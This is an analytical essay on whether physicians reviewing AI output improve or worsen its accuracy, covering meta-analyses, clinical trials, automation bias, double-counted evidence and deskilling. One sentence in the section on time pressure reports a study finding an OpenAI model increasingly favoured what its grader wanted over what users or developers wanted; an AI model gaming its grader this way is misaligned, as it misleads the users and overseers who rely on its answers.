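The number of overrides is a poor guide to their quality. Hiring managers who made more exceptions chose worse workers, but bail judges who overruled the algorithm more often did not clearly do better or worse. The judges' experience, political party and whether they had a law degree didn't predict their performance either. Former police officers were less likely to be among the better judges, but Angelova and colleagues had no firm explanation for this.

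Some judges seem to be consistently better than others. Among 54 judges with enough cases, those who outperformed their colleagues in the first half of their cases tended to do so in the second half, with a correlation of about 0.64 after allowing for chance. This doesn't show that the best judges beat the algorithm. The estimate that 10% did so has a standard error of about 6 points, so the true share could be close to zero or as high as a fifth. The "high-skill" judges whose habits the study describes probably include some who did worse than the algorithm, because the group covers every judge whose estimated probability of doing worse was below 90%.

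A court that wanted to let only its best judges overrule the algorithm would struggle to pick them out. The judges in the study had about 610 cases each and released about 500 of those defendants. With misconduct at 16%, chance alone gives a judge's rate a standard error of

√(0.16 × 0.84 / 500) ≈ 0.016

or 1.6 percentage points. The average judge did worse than the algorithm by 2.4 points, which is only one and a half times as large. More than three years of decisions would therefore not be enough to show reliably whether a typical judge's overrides were doing harm. A physician who overrules an AI twenty times a year would leave far less to go on.

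## Do clinicians with AI do better than the AI alone?

A single physician overrules an AI too rarely for anyone to judge the results, but an experiment can pool many people's decisions. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) reviews 106 experiments that scored people alone, the AI alone, and people with the AI on the same task. On average, people with the AI did worse than the better of the two alone.

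### What 106 experiments found

The experiments came out between January 2020 and June 2023. Some tested doctors, while others tested students or people doing paid tasks online. Vaccaro and colleagues put all the results on one scale:

*g* = (*C* − *B*) / *s*

Here *C* is the average score of people with AI, *B* is the average score of people alone or of the AI alone, whichever was higher, and *s* is the standard deviation of the scores. The pooled result was −0.23 (confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). On a test with a standard deviation of 10 points, that would mean people with AI averaged 2.3 points less than the better of people alone and the AI alone.

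People with AI scored 0.64 standard deviations higher than people alone. When people alone did better than the AI, the combination outperformed both (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI did better than people, the combination did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54).

In one set of experiments, people helped by an AI did worse than the AI alone on one task and better on another. The AI was right 73% of the time on both. People spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy on their own and 69% with the AI's help, 4 points below the AI alone. On pictures of birds, they scored 81% on their own and 90% with the AI's help, 17 points above the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at noticing when the AI is wrong. That is plausible, but they did not test it.

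The comparison is slightly biased against the combination. Even if people and AI are equally good, one will score higher by chance, and the combination is then compared with that higher score. The results also varied enormously between experiments (I² of 97.7%), so the average is a poor guide to any particular job. The experiments end in June 2023, only months after large language models such as ChatGPT became widely available, and most of the AI systems tested were much weaker than the ones physicians can use now.

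### Learning when to trust the AI

Participants in these experiments had little chance to find out when the AI was reliable. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, which first appeared in December 2025, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the 74 papers that reported the experiments. A typical study gave people about 30 cases in one session, with no practice and no feedback on whether each answer was right. Participants learned the right answers as they went along in only 10 of the 74 papers.

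Those 10 studies had somewhat better results. With feedback, people and AI together scored slightly above the better of the two (*g* of 0.12), and without it they scored slightly below (−0.17). Chance could explain either figure. The contrast was sharper when the AI also explained its answers:

- **Explanations with feedback.** The combination did better than either alone, with a *g* of 0.30, but the interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48.
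- **Explanations without feedback.** The combination did clearly worse, with a *g* of −0.31 and an interval from −0.48 to −0.11.

An explanation may make a wrong answer more convincing, and feedback may teach people to spot the error. But only 24 of the 370 results came from people who received both explanations and feedback, and no study gave feedback to only some of its participants. Studies that gave feedback may also differ from the rest in other ways, as Berger and colleagues acknowledge.

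Hospitals would find it hard to provide this kind of feedback. A participant classifying birds can learn the answer in a second, but a physician may wait weeks to find out whether a diagnosis was right, and may never find out if the patient goes elsewhere. By the time the physician does find out, the hospital may have a newer version of the AI with different weaknesses.

### AI alone against physicians alone

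The two most prominent medical studies of 2026 tested new AI systems against physicians, but not against physicians who were using those systems.

Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports results on simulated cases for MAI-DxO, which asks questions, orders tests and revises its diagnosis as the answers come in. MAI-DxO found the right diagnosis in 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while physicians with textbooks and online references found it in 36%. On more ordinary emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians 47%.

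EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) adds that physicians without references scored 22% on the hard cases. The system therefore looks nearly four times as accurate as the physicians, compared with a little over twice when they can use references. The physicians also worked alone, without the specialists a hospital would normally call in. Microsoft plans a study with real patients in Boston, but as EconoTimes describes it, it will compare the system with physicians who assess the patients independently. It won't show what happens when physicians review the system's answers.

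The other study, *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026), tested OpenAI's o1 models, which reason at length before they answer, on both simulated and real cases. The real cases were the records of 76 patients from a Boston emergency department. The AI and two senior physicians each read what was in the record at three points in the patient's stay, then listed possible diagnoses. Two other physicians scored the lists and could almost never tell which came from the AI.

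| Point in the patient's stay | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arrival, when staff decide how urgent the case is | 51 of 76 | 42 | 38 |
| After the emergency physician's examination | 55 | 47 | 40 |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 62 | 60 | 53 |

The figures show the patients for whom the list included the exact diagnosis or one very close to it. The AI's lead was largest on arrival, when the least information was available, and its lead over the better physician had almost disappeared by admission. Neither physician met the patients, so they couldn't use what a treating physician sees and hears. OpenAI has since replaced o1 with stronger models, so a current model would probably do better.

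On five simulated cases about treatment, the o1 model scored 89% and physicians with GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, scored 41%. GPT-4 scored 42% by itself, so physicians did about as well as the AI they had. The study didn't test physicians with o1, so the gap doesn't show that physicians make a good AI's answers worse.

A letter in response, *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, argues that the 55-point gap between o1 and unaided physicians on these cases is not clear evidence that the model is better. A scoring scheme that gives points for each sensible step favours longer lists, which a language model can produce without fatigue. That may explain some of the gap, but probably not all of it, since GPT-4 can write long lists too.

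### Physicians who could use the AI

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, did test physicians with the AI. They gave 70 American physicians up to six simulated cases and a version of GPT-4 with special instructions, in one of two workflows:

1. **AI first.** The physician read the AI's diagnoses and suggested next steps before giving any.
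2. **AI second.** The physician answered with the usual references, then saw the AI's analysis and could revise the answer.

Everett and colleagues tested physicians working with an AI that gave its diagnosis either before or after theirs. In both arrangements, the AI then wrote a summary of where it and the physician agreed and disagreed, with criticisms of each diagnosis. Physicians scored 85% when the AI went first, 82% when it went second, and 75% with the usual references alone. The AI alone averaged 87%, with a median of about 90%. The trial found no statistically significant difference between the AI alone and the physicians who used it, but it was too small to show that they were equally good.

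The 75% came from the first answers of physicians in the AI-second group, before they saw the AI's analysis. Some of their rise to 82% may therefore have come from reconsidering the case. On the final diagnosis and next steps, their scores went up in 52 cases and down in 12.

The AI's second opinion was also not fully independent of the physician's, and an AI that repeats a physician's ideas is unlikely to catch the physician's mistakes. In 58 cases, Everett and colleagues compared the physician's first three diagnoses with the list the AI was supposed to produce independently. The AI's list included all three in 3% of cases when the AI went first, but in 48% when it had already seen the physician's answer.

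Three earlier experiments also used simulated cases and compared the same three arrangements. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) tested diagnosis with ordinary GPT-4, using the cases and scoring scheme that Everett's team later used. Goh and colleagues (2025) tested 92 physicians on the five treatment cases that Brodeur's team reused. McDuff and colleagues (2025) tested 20 internists and a medical language model from Google on 302 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and counted an answer as correct if the right diagnosis was among the first ten listed.

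The last column shows how much of the AI's lead the physicians gained by using it:

(score with AI − score without) / (score of AI alone − score without)

| Experiment | Physicians without AI | Physicians with AI | AI alone | Share of the AI's lead gained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everett, diagnosis (2026), AI first | 75% | 85% | 87% | 83% |
| Everett, diagnosis (2026), AI second | 75% | 82% | 87% | 58% |
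| Goh, treatment decisions (2025) | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% | 91% |
| McDuff, difficult diagnoses (2025) | 44.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% | 50% |
| Goh and Gallo, diagnosis (2024) | 74% | 76% | 92% | 11% |

Physicians with AI never did better than the AI alone, and scored from under a point to 16 points lower. Vaccaro and colleagues found the same pattern wherever the AI was stronger than the humans. The AI alone scored about the same in Everett's trial as in the 2024 experiment, and so did physicians without AI. The two trials differed mainly in how physicians used the model, so Everett and colleagues credit the extra gain in their trial to the workflow. This is reasonable, although the trials also had different physicians and different graders.

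### When the patients are real

Studies of real patients are scarcer, and none of them randomised patients between AI alone and a physician with AI. One of them, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), reports a trial at 16 clinics run by Penda Health in Kenya. Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma rather than a medical degree, provide most of the care there. The trial randomised 103 of them to work with or without a language model that read their notes and showed a red alert when it classified something as incorrect or harmful.

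Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of 4,693 patients in the AI group and 2.0% of 4,654 in the group without AI. After adjustment for clinic and clinical officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the AI, but the interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment probably reversed the direction because the two groups' patients were distributed differently across clinics. At one clinic, for example, officers with the AI saw 329 patients and officers without it saw 24.

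The trial had no AI-alone group, but an expert panel reviewed 1,000 of the red alerts and rated 92% of the AI's advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinical officers followed the advice fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%, and the panel thought their choice was justified in only 28%. In these cases, officers would probably have satisfied the panel more often by following the AI's advice fully.

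That is the best evidence from real patients that people reject good advice. But it covers only cases in which the AI had objected to what the officer wrote, so it can't show how the AI would do across a whole day's patients. The officers may also have known things that weren't in the record, such as that a family couldn't pay for a test.

Zeltzer and colleagues compared AI and physicians more directly, in 461 real online visits. The AI interviewed each patient through a structured chat and recommended treatment. A physician with access to that recommendation then saw the patient and decided on treatment. Reviewers rated the AI's recommendations higher than the physicians' final ones. Ezekiel Emanuel and Abe Baker-Butler describe the study in a letter printed in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (Wachter, 2026).

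Nobody had prepared these cases for the AI, so the result is harder to dismiss than a win on simulated patients. But Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine* sets out several weaknesses in the study. The visits were for simple complaints, mostly respiratory or urinary. The reviewers knew which recommendation came from the AI. In 21% of cases the AI was not confident enough to recommend anything, so a service without physicians would have had to send those patients somewhere else. Physicians also had access to the AI's recommendations but may not have read them, and a physician who never opened the advice can't be said to have overruled it.

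### Combining answers by arithmetic

People and AI can do better together than either does alone if a formula combines their answers, with no human review. Berger and colleagues note that such gains are well documented. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) combined physicians' diagnoses with those of five language models on more than 2,000 short simulated cases. Mixed groups were more accurate than physicians or models, whether alone or in groups of their own kind, because people and models made different mistakes.

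An invented example shows how physicians can improve on an AI that is more accurate than they are. Suppose the AI is right in 80 of 100 cases. Three physicians, each right in 60, diagnose the same patients without seeing the AI's answer or each other's. The AI's answer stands unless at least two physicians agree on a different one.

If the physicians' mistakes have nothing to do with the AI's, the chance that at least two of them are right is

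3 × 0.6² × 0.4 + 0.6³ ≈ 0.65

so they fix about 13 of the AI's 20 errors. They spoil a correct answer only when two of them make the same mistake. If each physician's wrong answers are spread evenly over ten possible diagnoses, that happens in about 4 of the other 80 cases. The group gets 89 right.

The example overstates how well the group would do, because a case that misleads an AI will often mislead physicians too. If the physicians were right only where the AI was right, they would correct none of its errors. The method also needs three physicians to diagnose each patient from scratch, which few hospitals could afford to do routinely. Still, Zöller's result means that physicians can have useful information even when the AI is better than any of them. A reviewer who sees the AI's answer first may not contribute that information.

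### The case for AI without physicians

In August 2026, *JAMA* published an article that took the evidence much further. In *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, Emanuel, Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla argue that AI alone will soon give better care than physicians, with or without AI, at five tasks:

- drawing out the facts that matter from the patient
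- listing possible diagnoses
- choosing tests
- prescribing treatment that follows guidelines
- managing chronic diseases

They argue that once AI alone is consistently better than people alone, adding a person to correct its errors will probably make its performance worse. They expect that by 2030 AI will be ready to do some of this work unsupervised.

Emanuel is a bioethicist and former White House adviser. According to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026), Neal Khosla is chief executive of Curai Health, and Vinod Khosla has investments in Curai Health and OpenAI. Both Khoslas could profit if hospitals and regulators accept the argument. This is a reason to check how well the evidence supports the argument, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

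The article bases its claim about human review on Vaccaro's meta-analysis and a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies. The 2025 review found that teams of physicians and AI "neither outperformed medical AI alone" nor beat the better of the two. So physicians added nothing measurable, which is a weaker finding than that they made the AI worse. It would justify dropping physicians' review to save their time, but it doesn't show that patients are safer without that review.

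The article is right that a tipping point must exist if reviewers stay as they are. Suppose a reviewer fixes 30% of an AI's errors and spoils 2% of its correct answers. With an AI that is right in 800 of 1,000 cases, the reviewer fixes 60 errors and spoils 16 correct answers, a clear gain. With an AI that is right in 950, the same reviewer fixes 15 and spoils 19. If *p* is the share of cases that the AI gets right, review adds correct answers as long as

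0.30 × (1 − *p*) > 0.02 × *p*

which holds until *p* reaches about 94%.

But this calculation does not depend on how accurate the physician is without the AI, so the tipping point may come before or after the AI becomes more accurate than the physician. It also depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If missing an AI error does ten times as much harm as changing a correct AI answer to a wrong one, review helps until the AI is right more than 99% of the time.

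Nobody has measured these two rates well for physicians who review a current model's output, and the rates may change. As an AI improves, its remaining errors may be harder to spot. Emanuel and his co-authors also warn that physicians will lose skills as they rely on AI, which would make them fix even fewer errors. These are good reasons to expect the tipping point eventually, but they don't show that it has already come for any particular task.

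The article cautions that most of the evidence comes from simulated patients, and that a few recent studies found physicians alone did as well as AI or better, for example on cases with unusual features. It also notes that AI can't deliver a baby or perform a colonoscopy. The conclusion quoted by epocrates, a reference service for clinicians, is that better care from AI alone is "unsettling but seems probable", which is more cautious than most of the headlines.

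### What critics replied

Robert Wachter, a physician whose book *A Giant Leap* the article criticises, accepts much of the article's argument. He agrees that AI will often beat physicians when someone gives it a well-chosen set of facts, and that physicians may sometimes get in the way. But he objects that physicians do much more than diagnose and choose treatments. He compares them to a hotel doorman, whose other work the hotel discovers only after replacing him with an automatic door.

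Wachter also doubted that AI could get the right facts from patients, who often don't know which of their symptoms matter. He cited an Oxford study in which an AI did much worse when laypeople described cases to it than when it received a written case summary. In a reply that Wachter published, Emanuel and Baker-Butler point out that these people were describing someone else's case, not their own symptoms. One participant turned "the worst headache" of a patient's life into a bad headache, and the two argue that a real patient would not have made that mistake.

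Their own main example, a Google chatbot called AMIE that interviews patients, has a similar weakness. Expert physicians rated AMIE favourably for drawing out patients' complaints in 97% of cases, compared with 50% for human physicians. But those patients were actors, who were also presenting someone else's case. An actor who has learned the right symptoms is easier to interview than a frightened person who has forgotten to mention a new drug. Zeltzer's study of real visits is better evidence, at least for simple complaints.

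Prasad, another physician, objects more broadly that a human expert had put together and checked every case on which a model beat physicians. This is true of the cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, but less true of the Boston emergency records, which Brodeur's team used as they were, and hardly true of Zeltzer's visits, where the AI gathered the facts itself. Even the Boston records, though, depended on what nurses and physicians had thought worth asking and writing down.

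Emanuel and Baker-Butler answer the doorman comparison by saying that keeping a doorman doesn't kill anyone, whereas physicians make the wrong diagnosis in about 12 million cases a year. They compare supervised AI to letting people drive cars with automatic safety features when driverless cars would cause fewer deaths. They assume that AI alone would make fewer or less harmful errors across ordinary practice, but the number of misdiagnoses shows only how much room there is to improve.

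The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest organisation of American physicians, was less willing to make concessions. In Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), its chief executive, John Whyte, said "physicians have to be in the loop" and asked whether anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them. He also doubted that performing a diagnostic test counts as practising medicine. Littrell's *Six physician groups push back on claims that AI is better informed* (2026) reports that in October the AMA and five specialty societies said that calling AI smarter than physicians diminishes physicians' expertise.

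Whyte is right that diagnosis is only part of a physician's work, and patients may well prefer a human being. But neither point shows that having a physician check an AI's diagnosis makes it more accurate. The AMA also has a stake in this, since it represents the physicians whose jobs are in question.

### From better answers to healthier patients

In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji raised a more testable objection, that research on AI may be repeating a mistake hospitals have made for decades. Hospitals have improved things that are easy to measure, such as whether physicians follow guidelines, and often found that patients did no better. Ranji cites the Kenyan trial, in which the AI improved clinical officers' notes and treatment plans but did not clearly reduce treatment failures.

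The Kenyan figures show how loose the connection can be. In an earlier field study of the same tool, covering 39,849 visits, Penda Health found 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had it, or one fewer for every 13.9 visits. That is a drop of about 7 percentage points, so clinicians without the AI must have been making treatment errors in roughly

7.2 / 0.13 ≈ 55%

of visits. Yet treatment failed in only about 2% of patients in the later trial. Most people who come to a clinic with a cough or a fever will recover even if the clinician makes a mistake.

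So a large improvement in decisions could produce a very small improvement in outcomes. If treatment failures fell by the same 13% as the errors, the failure rate would drop from 2.0% to 1.74%. A trial would need more than 40,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that drop, and Agweyu and colleagues had fewer than 5,000. Ranji is right that the trial did not show a benefit to patients, but it was too small to rule out a worthwhile one.

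Average accuracy can also hide which mistakes matter. Brodeur and colleagues scored written reasoning on 20 simulated cases, and o1 earned full marks in 78 of 80 attempts, compared with 28 of 80 for senior physicians. They also counted how many of the diagnoses too dangerous to miss each had listed. On that measure o1 was not significantly better than the physicians. The comparison was small, but a lead on the overall score clearly doesn't guarantee an equal lead on the cases that could kill someone.

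Higher scores can even accompany worse outcomes. In NICE-SUGAR, tight control brought patients' blood sugar closer to normal, but more of them died than under looser control. If reviewers grade an AI by how closely it follows a wrong guideline, an AI that follows it perfectly will get the highest score and harm more patients than physicians who sometimes ignore it.

One randomised trial cited in the *JAMA* article comes closer to measuring what patients need, because real patients used an AI for a job that physicians normally do. Medical Economics reports that patients with type 2 diabetes who used a voice-based AI to adjust their insulin reached the best dose in a median of 15 days, while those under a physician's usual care took more than 56. But the trial didn't compare the AI with a physician who reviewed the AI's doses. As with weaning from ventilators, much of the time saved may have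 come from checking more often. A nurse who phoned each patient every day with a written protocol might have been just as quick.

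## Why do reviewers accept wrong advice and reject right advice?

A good AI can fail to help experts even when they pay attention to it. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays with and without predictions from an AI that was more accurate than 78% of them. Seeing the predictions moved the radiologists' estimates closer to the AI's, but did not make those estimates more accurate on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight when they added new information, and too much when they only repeated what the radiologists had already seen.

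### Counting the same evidence twice

The X-rays came from 324 past patients, and the radiologists estimated the probability of each condition. Agarwal and colleagues varied whether the radiologists also saw the AI's estimate, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. Most chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers scored the answers against the combined opinion of five experienced chest radiologists.

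Clinical history, which the AI did not use, made the radiologists slightly more accurate. The AI's confident predictions that a condition was absent also made them more accurate, but its uncertain predictions made them less accurate, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. More information should not make people less accurate on average if they combine it correctly with what they already know, so the radiologists must have been combining the AI's predictions badly with their own judgement.

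Agarwal and colleagues compared several models of how this happened. In the one that fitted best, the radiologists treated the AI's evidence as independent of their own, although both came from the same X-ray. They also gave it a weight of only 0.26, where 1 would be full weight. In a slightly simplified form, their final estimate was

final odds = own odds × (AI's evidence)^0.26

Here "AI's evidence" is the odds implied by the AI's estimate, divided by the odds for a typical patient.

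Suppose that 10% of patients have pneumonia, which is odds of 1 to 9. A radiologist sees a shadow that is six times as common in patients with pneumonia as in other patients, which raises the odds to 6 to 9, or a probability of 40%. The AI also gives 40%, but it bases this on the same shadow, so the radiologist should stay at 40%. A radiologist who counts the shadow again at full weight multiplies the odds by six a second time, which gives 36 to 9, or 80%. With a weight of 0.26, the AI's evidence multiplies the odds by only 6^0.26 ≈ 1.6, and the estimate rises to about 52%. The low weight makes the error smaller, but counting the shadow twice still leads the radiologist to think pneumonia more likely than not.

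Now suppose the AI has detected a faint sign that the radiologist missed. The radiologist's own estimate is 10%, the same as for a typical patient, and the AI's is 90%. The radiologist has no other evidence, so the correct estimate is 90%. The AI's evidence should multiply the odds by 81, but with a weight of 0.26 it multiplies them by only 81^0.26 ≈ 3.1. The radiologist ends up with an estimate of about 26% and probably rejects the correct advice.

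Giving the AI too little weight would reduce the radiologists' gain from it, but would not make them worse than they were without it. The double counting explains the harm, especially when the AI is uncertain. If a radiologist's own estimate is 40% and the AI's is 30%, the AI's lower figure should reassure them. But 30% is well above the typical 10%, so a radiologist who counts it as new evidence becomes more worried. In the experiment, when the AI's estimates were between 20% and 60%, radiologists raised their own on average, where correct reasoning would have lowered them.

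Agarwal and colleagues did not preregister this part of the analysis, and another kind of mistake might produce a similar pattern. Results also varied a good deal around the average, and 48% of the radiologists did improve with the AI. But distrust does not obviously explain the low weight they gave the AI's advice, because only 16% said they thought the AI was inaccurate. In a separate experiment, *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) also found that people gave too much weight to their own first assessment, although the AI was often more accurate.

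### After an algorithm makes a mistake

Agarwal and colleagues compare the low weight to "algorithm aversion", which Dietvorst and colleagues described in 2015. In those experiments, participants chose whether their pay would depend on an algorithm's forecasts or a person's. Those who had first watched the algorithm make forecasts were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it do better than the person. Every forecasting algorithm makes mistakes, and people may lose confidence in a good one when they see them.

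Those participants were not experts in what they were forecasting, but clinicians may react similarly. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, describes research in which clinicians' trust in an AI fell sharply after they saw it make mistakes, even though the AI was performing about as well as expected.

Researchers disagree about whether people are generally harder on machines than on humans. According to *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026), Madhavan and Wiegmann found that people penalised machine experts more heavily than human ones for the same error rate, while other researchers have found that people rely more on advice from an algorithm. Gaube and colleagues gave participants advice written entirely by humans but labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice made participants less accurate whatever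 the label. Some of what researchers call automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite available evidence that it is wrong, may therefore be a tendency to accept any advice.

### Deliberately faulty advice

Training physicians in how AI goes wrong does not seem to be enough to protect them from its mistakes. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 randomised trial, 44 physicians in Pakistan each diagnosed six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

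Half of the physicians received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. They scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for those who received error-free recommendations. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (confidence interval 8 to 20). If the errors affected scores only in the three cases that contained them, the difference in those cases was about 28 points.

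The trial overstates how much the faulty advice misled physicians, because the comparison group had correct advice on all six cases. A physician who recognized every error would still have had no useful help with three of them, and might have scored lower just for that reason. The trial would have needed a third group without AI to separate the loss of help from the effect of being misled.

In a 2023 study in *JAMA*, Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with acute breathing failure from written cases and chest X-rays. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. Predictions from an ordinary AI model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points. The researchers also built biased models, including one that diagnosed pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over whatever the X-ray showed. Predictions from the biased models lowered accuracy to about 62%,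 11.3 points below the clinicians' accuracy without AI.

### Explanations that don't expose the error

Jabbour and colleagues also tested whether explanations helped clinicians spot the bias. Some clinicians saw a heat map marking the parts of the X-ray that most influenced the model. With a biased model, the map could highlight areas unrelated to the disease, which should have been a warning. Yet the accuracy of clinicians who saw a biased model's heat maps still fell by 9.1 points. This was 2.3 points better than without the explanation, but the confidence interval ran from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. The heat maps may have reduced the harm a little, but most of it remained.

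A heat map helps only if the clinician looks at it critically and knows which areas should matter. Written explanations are easier to follow, but can be more persuasive than they should be. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites research by Umerenkov and colleagues in which a language model's explanations made physicians more likely to agree with its diagnoses, even though the explanations contained a fair number of errors. This fits what Berger and colleagues found for explanations without feedback.

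### Who resists bad advice?

Experience gives reviewers some protection against accepting wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system look reliable, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

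| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did about equally well when the suggestions were correct, so a hospital could not have used those cases to tell which radiologists would resist a bad suggestion. When the suggestion was wrong, even the most experienced group erred more often than not. As in the trial in Pakistan, some of the drop in accuracy from correct to wrong suggestions probably came from losing the help of a correct suggestion, not from being misled. The study can't separate the two because the radiologists read no cases without AI.

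Critical care physicians handled poor advice about sepsis much better. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave 228 of them up to six difficult cases, for which a panel of five specialists had rated every possible treatment. The AI had performed well on past patients overall, but its advice on these cases was often poor. Physicians who always followed the one treatment it recommended would have chosen one of the best treatments only 31.8% of the time. Those who saw the recommendation chose one of the best treatments 56.3% of the time, compared with 47.1% for physicians without AI. The improvement over unaided physicians could be due to chance, but the physicians who saw the recommendation had plainly not just followed it.

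The AI did influence them. With the recommendation on screen, they chose exactly that treatment in 27% of decisions, compared with 8% without it, and they showed no clear sign of following it less often when it was poor. But they often changed a poor recommendation into a similar but better plan, for example by giving somewhat less fluid. A few said the AI had made them think harder, and one wrote, "I felt like someone else was watching over me".

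Sivaraman and colleagues also tried formats that left more of the decision to the physician, such as a list of treatments to avoid. They expected these to reduce reliance on bad advice, but physicians who saw that list chose one of the best treatments only 42.9% of the time. Several said they would rather know what to do than what not to do.

The task may partly explain the contrast with the diagnostic experiments. A physician can adjust a dose of fluid that looks too high, but a diagnosis of pneumonia is harder to correct in small steps. The sepsis physicians were also specialists who were better at these cases than the AI, and Vaccaro and colleagues found that combining humans and AI works best when the humans are better at the task.

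These clinicians were all working on test cases, where no patient could be harmed. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in real clinics, where researchers could not reliably distinguish the notes of physicians who had a chatbot's help from those of physicians who did not. The researchers took this as evidence that physicians were not copying the AI's assessments. It may be, but the notes would also look alike if physicians had copied a chatbot that agreed with them, or had hardly read its output.

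### Rare errors

Many experiments include wrong advice in a third or half of the cases so that there are enough errors to study. A good AI may be wrong much less often. Gérard Cachon, who studies business operations, argues in Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* that workers will put less effort into checking as AI improves, because they are less likely to find an error.

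Suppose a careful check takes five minutes and catches every error. If the AI is wrong in one case in ten, the reviewer spends 50 minutes for each error caught. If it is wrong in one case in 200, the reviewer spends 1,000 minutes, or nearly 17 hours. A unit with as many physicians as the one at Johns Hopkins might have time for that, but in a busier hospital the checks would probably become quicker and less careful.

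A reviewer who gives the same wrong answer as an AI may not have been misled by it. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which pathologists made 5,264 diagnoses with an AI's help. The AI was wrong in only 120 of them (2.3%), and the pathologists gave the same wrong answer in 93 of those 120 cases. In 81 of the 93, they had also been wrong when they read the case without AI. They had switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong one in the other 12.

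The pathologists made this mistake in just 12 of 5,264 cases, but they could make it only when the AI was wrong and their own diagnosis was right. There were at most 39 such cases, the 12 in which they switched and the 27 in which they did not match the AI's error. So when the AI contradicted a right diagnosis with a wrong one, they gave up the right one at least 31% of the time. Some of these changes may have been ordinary inconsistency, as with Goldberg's psychologists.

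The AI still helped overall, with pathologists changing a wrong diagnosis to a right one in 477 cases and a right one to a wrong one in 32. But the trial doesn't show whether pathologists were less careful because the AI rarely made errors. To find out, researchers would have to show two groups the same AI errors, mixed with many correct answers for one group and few for the other.

### Little time, and answers that are hard to check

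Time pressure can make bad advice more harmful without making people accept it more often. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. The experts first worked alone, then repeated the task with AI estimates at least two weeks later. Each time, half the images had a time limit.

Wrong AI estimates led experts to abandon correct judgements about 7% of the time. The time limit did not increase this rate, but it made the errors larger because experts moved further towards the AI's figure. The AI still improved their overall accuracy and offset some of the harm from the time limit. Hurried experts may therefore do better with AI than without it, but be less able to correct its errors. The experiment was small, and nobody knows whether the same would hold for a pathologist at the end of a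 long shift.

How well reviewers judge advice depends on how hard it is to check, as well as how much time they have. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to an algorithm more when its output is harder to verify independently. Training can add to this problem. Højmark and colleagues reported in July 2026 that later in a training run, an OpenAI model more often favoured what it had learned that a grader wanted over what users or developers wanted. An AI's wrong answer may therefore look right to a reviewer.

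### Do reviewers lose their skills?

A reviewer who relies on AI every day may also become worse at the task without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors examine the bowel with a camera and look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports on four Polish centres that began using AI at the end of 2021 to mark possible growths on the screen during the examination. From then on, the date of a patient's examination determined whether the AI was switched on.

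Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI in about the three months before and the three months after AI was introduced. The same 19 doctors, with an average of nearly 28 years' experience, performed both sets. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a fall of 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

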